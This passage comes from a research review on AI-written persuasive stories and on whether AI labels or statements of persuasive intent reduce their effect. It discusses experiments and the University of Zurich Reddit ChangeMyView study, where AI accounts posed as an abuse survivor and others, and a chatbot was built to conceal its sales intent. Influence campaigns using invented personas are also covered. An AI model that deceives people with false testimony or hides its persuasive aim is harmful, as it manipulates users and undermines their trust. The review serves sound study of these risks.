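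The label gave these participants little new information, since 98% of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI. Of those who did see it, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so few had overlooked it. Gallegos and colleagues' label gave readers more information but had no greater effect, which suggests that people don't see AI authorship in itself as a reason to resist an argument.

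The next table shows what else changed when the researchers added the intent disclosure to the AI label.

| Outcome | Change | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | +0.62 | +0.36 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | +0.49 | +0.31 |
| Anger (1–7) | +0.13 (could be due to chance) | +0.11 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | −5.02 | −0.22 |
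| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| Support for penalising the campaign (1–7) | +0.35 | +0.28 |

One of the persuasion knowledge questions was whether people had been aware during the chat that their partner was trying to persuade them. The results fit the persuasion knowledge model and suggest that people resisted more by arguing than by getting angry. In the chat logs, 15.5% of people who saw the intent disclosure openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label. But the researchers measured counterarguing after opinions, so they can't show that counterarguing caused the resistance.

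People who saw the campaign's purpose were also more inclined to call an organisation that runs such a campaign untrustworthy or to want it held publicly accountable. A health service that states its aim in print might face some of the same disapproval, even from readers who agree that walking is good for them.

The disclosure revealed the purpose, the method and the order to conceal the purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested these only together, so any one of them could account for most of the effect. The order to conceal may well have been the most damaging, because it gave people a reason to think the campaign dishonest. A health service that openly states its aim would have no such order to reveal, so its notice might reduce persuasion much less.

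Only 79.1% of the people who saw the intent disclosure correctly recalled it at the end of the survey. If the disclosure affected only those people, its effect on them was about 8.6 points. That assumption is doubtful, since a notice can make someone wary during a chat even if they later forget it.

### What a notice has to tell people

Another experiment suggests that people are harder to persuade when they are told that a chatbot is politically biased against them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT had been trained on data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning, which included a photograph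 of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%.

People who saw this version wrote and argued more, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did. A notice that mentioned bias but not its direction had less effect. ChatGPT had been instructed to remain truthful, so the warning also made people less likely to accept a correction that most economists would endorse.

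Warnings about a persuader's tactics have had less success. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 666, 432 and 669 people rated political advertisements from Facebook. A pop-up covered some of the advertisements that matched the reader's personality. In the later studies, it warned that the advertisement seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". The pop-ups made no meaningful difference to how persuasive people found the advertisements. Readers probably already knew that a political advertisement was meant to persuade them. The studies did not measure whether their opinions changed.

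People who write with an AI may be just as hard to protect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. People wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue, and their attitudes moved towards the position its suggestions favoured. The researchers warned some people before or after writing that the AI was biased. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The As-If Machine also suggests text to people as they write, so a general warning might do little for its users.

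A notice may also describe a method that people can't see. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual reality headsets each argued with a chatbot four times. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to adapt to their apparent state. The researchers told participants about the sensing only halfway through. Before that, people rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the ordinary one on a seven-point scale, and afterwards only 0.33 points more.

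The adaptive chatbot moved opinions about 0.57 points further towards its own position, with no clear difference before and after the disclosure. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Since the disclosure always came halfway through, fatigue or practice could explain the lower ratings afterwards. Wei and colleagues also used "awareness" to mean whether people had been told about the sensing, and did not measure persuasion knowledge.

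In these studies, notices weakened persuasion when they told people which way someone was trying to sway them, but not when they only gave information about the author, the style or a general bias. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, and an experiment with sponsored books fits the pattern less well.

### Sponsored products in a shopping conversation

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested disclosure in an experiment where 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The system randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better or worse on average than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models.

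| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and concealed its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

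The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it is about a sixth of the gap between the promoting chatbot and the neutral one, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure removed half of their chatbot's effect. Salvi and colleagues also tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, which makes the comparison between the two versions imperfect.

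The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, or zero for people who reported no bias. Without labels, only 22.3% of people who used the openly promoting chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured (80.1%).

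Even with labels showing exactly which books were sponsored, the score was still only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot argued. Some may also have felt that labelled promotion did not count as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

The chatbot praised sponsored books, but it also raised doubts about the others or described them flatly, and people chose sponsored books most often in conversations where it did this. A "Sponsored" label on one book does not show that the chatbot has undersold the book next to it. A story can do the same, for example by giving the widower's friend who stays at home a dull life and few lines.

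Concealment made the chatbot harder to detect but also less persuasive, because it had to use its more obvious techniques less. It tailored its praise less to the reader and described the other books more fully. People still chose sponsored books far more often with the concealing chatbot than with the neutral one. The Umeå team's more imaginative stories for Lars may involve a similar trade-off, since an argument that readers barely notice may also persuade them less.

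After choosing a book, people could keep it or exchange it for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. In all three groups with a chatbot that promoted books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, which is roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they apparently still learned something new from the full explanation. Among people who had used an ordinary search, it fell by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

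### Training people in advance

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare people beforehand instead of attaching a notice to each message. Their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, has users play the role of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and then pick the better of two acceptable answers to earn a reward. Some exercises cover persuasion, including one on messages that encourage people to lose weight.

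The experiment had 274 American participants. About half completed the tutorial, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three AI agents: one that asked for a donation to a children's charity, one that tried to get money for no stated reason, or one that recommended particular hotels. The participants knew that the payments were simulated.

The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If an agent would otherwise persuade half the people it talked to, this would bring the share down to about 37%, or roughly a quarter fewer people. The confidence interval is wide. In this example, it runs from 26% to 49% of people persuaded, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

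Fan and colleagues found lower rates of persuasion in all three situations, including the appeal for the charity. People may simply have become more reluctant to do what an AI suggested, so the result does not show that they became better at recognising persuasion. Their ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose, but this did not explain the effect. The researchers tested people straight after the tutorial, and none of the agents told a story.

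### Whether the results apply to stories

The systems in these experiments argued, advised or suggested wording, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot to build a logical case without emotional appeals. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that AI labels made no difference to how persuasive their messages were because factual arguments are credible whoever writes them. In a preprint of the same paper, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) expected labels to reduce persuasiveness more when AI text sounds more human. Chu and Liu's experiments support this, since their AI label made stories less absorbing and less persuasive.

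The closest tests of disclosing a story's persuasive intent used advertisements made by people. *Affective resistance to narrative persuasion* (Appel, 2022) reports two experiments. In the first, viewers found advertisements with a story cornier and less authentic than those without one. In one of the stories, two girls make a Christmas video about their late grandmother that moves their grandfather to tears. In the second experiment, Appel warned half the viewers that the advertisement was meant to manipulate them and explained how stories do this.

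The warning made Appel's viewers find the advertisements cornier and less absorbing, and both effects led to less favourable attitudes and weaker intentions. It had no effect on counterarguing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants raised more objections when the intent was disclosed, whereas Appel's viewers seem to have enjoyed the story less. If the same is true of written stories, a notice could protect readers from a story's influence largely by making the story less enjoyable.

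In *The Moderating Effect of Manipulative Intent and Cognitive Resources*, Wentzel, Tomczak and Herrmann (2010) found that people preferred advertisements with a story to plain ones, but not when an intent to manipulate was obvious. Obvious intent weakened this preference much less when people were also thinking about something else. A reader who skims the newsletter may therefore see the health service's notice but make little use of it.

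An intent disclosure might affect readers of stories more than chatbot users. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure works by giving people information they don't already have. Even without any notice, their participants scored about 4.6 out of 7 for persuasion knowledge, so many already suspected what the chatbot was doing. In the Umeå study, readers saw no clear purpose in nearly half of their judgements of persuasive stories, so a plain statement of intent would have told them much more than it told the chatbot users.

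On the other hand, people may forget the notice. A fifth of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could not correctly recall a disclosure that had stayed on screen throughout the chat. A notice above a story appears only once, before the reader turns her attention to the story. Printing it at the end would not disturb her absorption, but the story may already have persuaded her by then. Warning people after they had used the biased writing assistant did not undo its effect.

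Another problem with AI labels is that they would have to appear on every AI-written story, including a bedtime story meant only to help a child sleep. If labels make stories less absorbing, harmless fiction would suffer too, and readers would still not know which stories were meant to persuade them. Disclosing intent would affect only stories written to persuade.

### The missing experiment

An experiment with six groups could test these possibilities. Each participant would see one of three notices and read one AI-written story, either with or without a persuasive aim.

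| Story | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to get readers walking | Story only | "AI-generated" | "AI-generated. We want this story to get you walking every day." |
| Written only to entertain | Story only | "AI-generated" | "AI-generated. We want this story to entertain you, nothing more." |

Every notice is true. The intent disclosure gives only the purpose, without the details of method and concealment that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr added. The researchers would need many matched pairs of stories on several topics, so that the result does not depend on one story about a likeable widower.

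About a week before reading, participants would rate how worthwhile a daily walk is, among questions on other subjects so that the rating doesn't reveal the topic. They would rate it again straight after the story and four weeks later, when they would also report how often they had walked. For each notice, the readers of the entertaining stories would be the control group.

Asking people about a story's perceived purpose can make them suspicious, so only half of each group should answer these questions on the first day, after rating their beliefs. The other half should answer them four weeks later. Comparing the two halves' beliefs at four weeks would show whether the questions had acted as a warning. In the groups with an intent disclosure, a correct answer might only show that people had read the notice, so recognition should be judged from the other four groups.

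Participants should also rate their absorption and enjoyment, list any objections and say whether they remember a notice. If the intent disclosure weakened persuasion and produced more objections while absorption stayed the same, the results would resemble those for the chatbot. If absorption fell and objections did not rise, they would resemble those for Appel's advertisements. Ratings of the entertaining stories would show how much an AI label reduces enjoyment of harmless fiction. If the disclosure reduced the story's effect on the first day but not after four weeks, people would probably have forgotten the notice and kept the belief.

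The disclosure might persuade people by itself, since it tells them that a health service thinks walking is worth promoting. To measure this, a small extra group could read only the disclosure.

The study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the intent disclosure reduced the story's effect by 4 points. This assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 20 and that starting scores explain half of their variation. Testing recognition requires more people, because detecting weak skill (a d′ of 0.32) takes about 300 judgements of each kind of story and only half of each group would answer on the first day. Each group would therefore need 600 people, for a total of 3,600. If a fifth dropped out before the follow-up, enough would remain for the belief comparison. Differences between individual stories would increase the number needed.

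Even this design requires everyone to read the story. Outside an experiment, people who see the health service's aim at the top of the page can skip it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study had the same limitation because it required at least two rounds of conversation. A further group could choose among several stories, each with its notice beside the title. If few people chose the walking story after seeing its purpose, disclosure would be reducing its influence mainly by reducing its readership.

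## Observed cases of undisclosed AI persuasion through personal stories

Outside experiments, readers can skip a story if they know it is meant to persuade them, which gives persuaders a reason to hide that aim. The best-documented case of undisclosed AI persuasion took place on the Reddit debate forum r/ChangeMyView. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran accounts there that posted AI-written comments as if people had written them, including some that told invented life stories.

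### The experiment on ChangeMyView

The researchers have stayed anonymous, but a draft of their results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. For personalised replies, a second model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model with extra training on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

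404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that the prompt for guessing users' personal details stated that they had given informed consent, although they had not. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of the comments. One account posed as a man who was abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman, and recalled that "we all kept quiet". Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed first-hand experience from working at a domestic violence shelter.

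The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told users on 26 April. They wrote in their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again.

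That committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the study was valuable and the risks minimal. Within days of the announcement, Reddit had banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers had decided not to publish.

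According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers argued that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of an attempt to persuade them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its users. Such a copy could replace only part of the Zurich experiment, because it cannot show how the original posters would have answered a new comment.

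### Who noticed

According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because one of the forum's rules had probably discouraged such accusations. In their announcement, the moderators reassured users that the rule did not stop them from discussing fake AI accounts in that thread, which suggests that it did in other threads. Reddit also hid the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, so the platform had evidently noticed something about those accounts, though not necessarily their writing.

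Unlike the woman with the newsletter, the posters knew that the replies were meant to persuade them. They had asked for counterarguments, and the forum requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the original opinion. But they didn't know that an AI had written the comments, that the life stories were false, or that they were taking part in an experiment.

### Whether the comments changed minds

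The researchers counted deltas, the marks that posters award to comments that changed their view. Personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies from the forum-trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The gap between personalised and generic replies could easily be due to chance, so the results give no sign that profiling people made the comments more persuasive.

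The comparison with humans is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to receive an AI or a human reply. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who quickly wrote a sentence, whereas each AI comment was chosen from 16 candidates. The system also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers reported that the AI's advantage remained after they adjusted for how quickly each reply appeared. But as The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) points out, the comparison assumes that none of the other commenters were using AI.

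The reported rates may also be too high because the researchers left out deleted posts. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but 583 of these later disappeared from the forum. Leaving them out would inflate the rates if people who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts. Assuming that the three groups were equal in size, the rates imply about 70 deltas. If none of the deleted posts had produced one, the overall rate would be 6.6%. The final totals given by The Decoder, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give a rate of 7.7%. Both figures are more than twice the human rate, although a fair comparison would have to treat deleted posts the same way for humans.

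A delta is also a less precise measure than ratings taken before and after reading. In an example from the draft, a poster awards one for help in considering "factors that I previously ignored", which does not require giving up the opinion. Nobody asked the posters for their views again later. Because the researchers did not randomly vary whether a comment contained an invented life story, their results cannot show whether the stories made any difference.

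### What the comments contained

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI-written comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*, using the language model Llama 3.3 to code each comment for references to identity, claims to authority, and agreement or disagreement with the other person.

| What the comment contained | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of identity | 1,030 | 67.2% |
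| An identity claimed for the writer | 657 | 42.9% |
| A reference to someone else's identity | 707 | 46.1% |
| Authority from personal experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Authority from an outside source | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Authority from formal qualifications | 59 | 3.9% |
| Agreement or concession | 1,112 | 72.6% |
| Disagreement | 1,429 | 93.3% |

The 67.2% figure combines identities that the accounts claimed for themselves with identities they attributed to others, so it does not show that two-thirds of the comments told a false life story. The second category was supposed to cover only references to the person being answered, but the published examples include mentions of "teenagers" and "American tourists". The 42.9% of comments that claimed an identity for the writer are closer to false testimony, though even these include passing remarks, such as "I work in tech", that are hardly stories.

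Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity codes on 100 comments and found no systematic errors. For authority and agreement, they relied on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme on similar texts. The figure for personal experience may be too high, since one example coded as personal experience defends school detention in general terms, at least in the excerpt they print.

They also concluded that the AI accounts disagreed more and claimed authority more often than people on the forum do. However, their figures for human comments come from other studies, and they leave a comparison within the same threads to future work. The forum's rules explain some of the disagreement, because they require it in direct replies. The high rate of concession is more informative, because no rule requires it. The typical comment apparently conceded a point to the poster and then argued against the rest.

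### False testimony and fiction

A language model invented both the abuse survivor and the widower in the walking story. Readers of ChangeMyView take "I was 15" as a report of something that happened to the person writing, while readers of a short story know, or can easily find out, that the widower may never have existed.

False testimony therefore deceives readers about facts that serve as evidence. If a shelter worker has seen a certain way of talking about men and women harm people in her care, that is some reason to think such talk is harmful. Readers lose that reason once they learn that she does not exist. The walking story offers no such evidence. A reader who finds out that the health service commissioned it learns why it was written, but she has not been lied to about anyone's life.

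The same 600-word story could be fiction or false testimony, depending on how it is presented. If the newsletter printed it under the heading "How I got back on my feet, by Brian, 71", it would be presenting an invented widower as a real person. A true account can also involve a language model, for example when a real person asks one to edit what he has written about his own life.

This difference affects which notice would help. An AI label on the survivor's comment would have given readers good reason to doubt that he existed, while a disclosure of persuasive intent would have added nothing to what was already clear from the forum's rules. For the walking story, disclosing the intent would have been more useful than an AI label.

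People already lie about their lives on pseudonymous forums, but a single operator with a language model can invent a suitable life for every argument, and readers who take the accounts for separate people will count them as separate witnesses. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator told Retraction Watch that claims such as being a sexual assault survivor were "manifestly untrue" and broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Whether a concealed aim is objectionable even without a false statement is a separate question about manipulation.

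### Whether stories go with changed minds

*ARGUS* covers 963,253 ChangeMyView comments from January 2013 to August 2015, long before language models could tell such stories. Seven students judged whether each of 620 posts and comments contained a story, and rated features such as suspense. The researchers trained models on these judgements and used them to score the full set. They then tested whether comments that were more story-like earned more deltas, which users award when a comment changes their view, allowing for length and for differences between individual commenters and posters.

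A comment one standard deviation more story-like than another had 57% higher odds of earning a delta. About 1.1% of comments earned one, so the increase would bring that rate to roughly 1.8%.

Curiosity, which in this study means that a text leaves out details of past events and makes the reader want to know them, had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation in curiosity was associated with 82% higher odds, compared with 16% for suspense, 6% for a clear order of events and 3% for consistent characters. The role of surprise is unclear. More surprise was associated with 11% lower odds, but when the researchers recorded only whether surprise was present, it was associated with 51% higher odds.

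These findings do not show that telling a story changes minds. The analysis did not account for topic, and commenters may tell stories only when they know the subject well, so their knowledge could be persuading readers instead. Two earlier studies of the forum found weaker links between stories and deltas. The students often disagreed about what counted as a story. Their agreement score was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

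In the Zurich experiment, the third model was trained on comments that had earned deltas, but its replies succeeded only about half as often as the generic ones. The two groups also used different models, so the training may not fully explain the gap. An experiment that randomly assigned consenting posters to the same argument with or without a personal story could show what the story contributes.

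### Invented people in influence campaigns

AI companies publish reports on users they have banned for covert influence campaigns. These reports describe many invented people but, so far, hardly any invented stories. For example, Michigan Public (2024) reported OpenAI's finding that an Israeli operation had used AI to write comments and to invent people, with short biographies, for fake accounts. A biography makes a comment seem to come from someone with a personal stake, but the comment itself may still be a plain argument rather than a story.

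OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the closest recent case. Operators probably in China posed as immigrants, mothers, students and workers living in the United States. They had ChatGPT write messages urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's failures. OpenAI describes these messages as encouragement and does not report that they told the senders' life stories. Most of the operation's other output was short comments and images.

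OpenAI also describes a separate campaign, again probably run from China, that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. It linked that campaign to a network of X accounts that did make personal claims, with users saying that their ChatGPT data had been stolen and their lives had suffered as a result. But OpenAI found no sign that its models had written these posts, so they are not a confirmed case of AI-written testimony. OpenAI was also the target of the claims, which gives it an interest in how people see them. It assessed that most posts from these campaigns drew little or no engagement.

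Even high engagement would be weak evidence about the text itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of AI-written posts in which some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the posting accounts. View counts also don't measure whether readers believed a post or recognised its purpose.

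The number of known cases is a poor guide to how common the practice is. The ChangeMyView experiment became public because the researchers reported themselves. OpenAI can examine the prompts of people who use its models, but not those of people running a model on their own computers, as some of the Chinese operators in its February 2026 report did. A company that had a model write customers' life stories for an advertisement would look like any other client asking for copy, and nobody would have a reason to investigate unless someone checked whether the customers existed.

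## Surveys of when readers want AI use disclosed

ChangeMyView's moderators objected to the Zurich experiment partly because their forum bans undisclosed AI content. Surveys suggest that many readers elsewhere also want to know when a writer has used AI, and care how. Hardly any of these surveys ask whether readers want to know what a text is meant to make them do.

### What makes disclosure seem necessary

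Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 American adults a short description of an imaginary situation. Some participants imagined reading a text written with AI, and others imagined writing one. The text was a personal statement, a cover letter, a software tutorial, a history article, a science fiction story or a travel blog post, and no rule forbade using AI. Participants answered yes or no to whether disclosing the AI use was necessary, and explained their answer.

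The vignettes also varied four details of how the writer had used AI. The table shows how much each detail multiplied the odds of a "yes", where 1 means no change. The figures for writers combine coefficients from the published model.

| Detail in the vignette | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer steered the AI towards a clear plan, instead of letting it lead (intentionality) | 0.29 | 1.36 |
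| The writer used much of the AI's text almost unchanged, instead of only as a reference (directness) | 2.56 | 2.27 |
| The writer could have produced something similar without AI (replaceability) | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| The writer put in a lot of effort (effortfulness) | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Whether the writer steered the AI made the largest difference to whether readers wanted disclosure. If 60% of readers wanted it when the writer let the AI lead, an odds ratio of 0.29 means about 30% would want it when the writer had a plan. The writer's effort made no reliable difference, although Fang and colleagues had expected people to want disclosure more when the writer had done little work.

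The result for replaceability is uncertain because an appendix prints the two wordings of this detail under the opposite labels. The error may be only in the appendix, but if the researchers also coded the answers this way, readers wanted disclosure more when the writer could have managed without AI.

In the walking story, the health service knew what it wanted and steered the AI towards it, which by itself would make readers less likely to think disclosure necessary. The newsletter then printed the text almost unchanged, which would make them more likely to. These two effects roughly cancel out in the statistical model. The vignettes described a plan for what the text should look like, not its effect on readers, so respondents may not have had persuasion in mind. But a disclosure rule based on their answers would be most lenient towards writers who knew exactly what they wanted from the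 AI, including anyone who uses it to persuade.

### Why writers might keep quiet

Fang and colleagues found that people who imagined being the writer were less likely than readers to think disclosure necessary. They reported 79.7% lower odds, but their model lets the gap vary with how the writer used AI. That figure applies only when the writer did little steering, made little effort, copied little and (by the paper's definition) could not have managed alone. Averaged over all combinations of these four factors, the odds were about 52% lower.

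The gap between readers and writers in wanting disclosure comes mostly from how they respond when the AI takes the lead. Readers then wanted disclosure much more. Writers wanted it slightly less, a change small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses is too large for that. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers credit themselves with too much of the result. They also think the true gap may be larger, since people who imagine being the writer may say yes to disclosure to seem honest.

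Writers who disclose AI use also risk losing readers. One participant wanted to disclose it but feared that doing so "could drive away potential readers who are critical of AI". *Online Storytelling Spaces*, by Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues, suggests that this fear is realistic. The paper analyses questionnaires completed between May and July 2024 by 157 readers and writers of fanfiction, stories that fans write about existing characters. In the survey, 86% said authors should disclose AI involvement, but 66% said that knowing an AI had generated a story would reduce their interest in it. One person described blocking anyone who admits to generating stories with AI.

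In a fanfiction community like the one surveyed, authors who disclose AI use lose readers. Undisclosed use may go unnoticed, since 66% of respondents were unsure whether they could identify an AI-written story. The respondents were committed fans, 92% of whom called fanfiction a space for human creativity, so readers of something like a health newsletter may care much less about AI use.

Readers may also think less of an author when told that AI was used. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 Japanese readers each read four texts and rate their authors. They then told readers that AI had generated or edited 0 to 100 percent of each text, and asked them to rate the author again. The percentages were invented, and GPT-4o had drafted every text. The higher the stated percentage, the more the author's ratings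 fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Some readers who were told "0%" praised the author's skill and sincerity.

### Whether the text's purpose matters

Fang and colleagues grouped their six texts by purpose: letting someone evaluate the writer, helping people learn, or entertaining them. Purpose had no detectable effect on whether people thought disclosure necessary, but the estimate is imprecise. The odds of a "yes" for entertainment texts could have been anywhere from about 20% lower than for evaluation texts to twice as high. Apart from applicants' attempts to make a good impression, none of the texts was meant to change what readers believe or do.

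Nevertheless, 129 participants brought up the purpose or setting of the text themselves in their explanations. Some of them judged how formal the situation was by whether the text was commercial, or whether it was written to achieve something or just for leisure, though Fang and colleagues do not say how many. One wrote that a travel blog needed no disclosure "if it's just for light entertainment". Another thought transparency mattered more if a tutorial "influences how users interact with important software".

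By that standard, the woman with the newsletter would see little need for a notice, because she took the walking story for a reflection on ageing. If she had known that a health service commissioned it to change her habits, she might have classed it with advertisements. People who judge by purpose can apply their rule correctly only if they recognise the purpose, and a persuasive story may prevent that.

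The study by Nakano and colleagues included a persuasive text, a comment on a news article, but they report no separate result for it. They grouped it with a political campaign speech and an apology letter in a category called "convince". In their model, at an average stated percentage of AI involvement, ratings of the author's trustworthiness fell by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale for this category. The drop was almost the same for descriptive texts, such as an encyclopedia entry, and larger for personal letters, at 1.1 points. Ratings of competence fell by about 0.4 points for the "convince" category and 0.6 for descriptive texts.

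Even these averages may be misleading for the persuasive comment, because they include reactions to an apology, which is a very different kind of text. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after learning that AI had written just 10% of it. If readers reacted more strongly than average to the apology, they must have reacted more mildly than average to the comment or the speech. All the ratings also measure readers' views of the author, not whether they accepted the argument.

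### Finding out afterwards

In the fanfiction survey, 58% of respondents said they would feel deceived if they discovered that a story they had already read was by an AI, while 9% said they would be impressed. These respondents were predicting their reactions, whereas *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* reports what people said after a real discovery.

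The researchers worked with an American school district of about 50,000 students that was redrawing its school boundaries. A language model combined residents' contributions into first-person stories, each drawing on at least three contributions but told by a single narrator. Of the 190 stories it wrote, the team dropped 66, edited 44 and left 80 unchanged. The scenes were supposed to come from real people, but no one had lived through the whole story, so the stories fall somewhere between fiction and testimony.

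In an experiment, 198 parents from outside the district each read four stories. One group's stories consisted mainly of experiences, another's mainly of opinions, and a third's of a mixture. A control group read residents' own words with minimal editing. On a five-point scale, respect for the perspective in the story averaged 3.72 for experiences, 3.77 for the mixture and 3.29 for opinions. Trust averaged 3.64 for experiences and 3.26 for opinions. In a secondary analysis, parents rated the experience stories about a third of a point higher than the residents' own words on both respect and trust. The versions did not differ reliably in how much they changed parents' views on school diversity.

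All these ratings came before the researchers mentioned AI. They then asked participants whether they thought an AI had generated the stories.

| What participants had read | Thought an AI had generated it |
|---|---|
| Residents' own words | 28.0% |
| AI-written, mainly opinions | 32.7% |
| AI-written, mainly experiences | 38.8% |
| AI-written, mixed | 48.0% |

The 28.0% who suspected an AI were wrong, because people had written those texts. Across the three AI-written versions, about 40% suspected an AI. With only around 50 people in each group, the 12-point difference could be due to chance. Many who suspected an AI may therefore have been expressing a general wariness that the question encouraged.

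When participants learned the truth, many said it changed nothing, because the views still seemed typical of real parents. Others found the stories less credible but still useful as examples. A few were angry. "I feel I have been scammed," wrote one person who had read the experience stories, and someone in the mixed group said, "I no longer value what I read." The researchers don't report how many people reacted in each way. They also didn't ask participants to rate their trust again, so it is unknown how much trust was lost.

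Residents of the district were more accepting. The researchers interviewed 21 of them and explained how the stories were made. Only five criticised the use of AI, and they did so in measured terms. Others thought it a sensible way to handle so much feedback and were reassured that people had checked the results. One parent approved of using AI to sort the responses but was uneasy about the single narrator, saying "we've just created an avatar parent."

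The researchers suggest that the residents were more accepting because they knew the context and had a stake in the decision. They add that people may be blunter in an anonymous text box than when speaking to a researcher. The residents may also have received a better explanation. The parents in the experiment learned that an AI had generated the stories, while the residents also heard why the district needed it and what people had done to check its work. News readers seem to want this kind of detail, since most participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) preferred a detailed notice to a single line. But the parents and residents were not randomly assigned to different explanations, so the cause remains uncertain.

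### What the answers can and cannot show

These surveys are good evidence that many people expect to be told about AI use and that some feel betrayed when they find out late. They cannot show whether a notice would protect anyone. One chatbot's disclosure of its intent to persuade did weaken persuasion, but AI labels had little effect in most experiments, so a reader who wants a label may get one and be persuaded just as much.

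Nakano and colleagues asked readers whether they could prevent an AI from influencing their everyday decisions. As the stated percentage of AI involvement rose, more confident readers lowered their ratings of how much the author cared by a smaller amount. These readers may understand AI better, or they may be less worried by it. The study did not test whether they were harder to persuade, so it does not show whether their confidence was justified.

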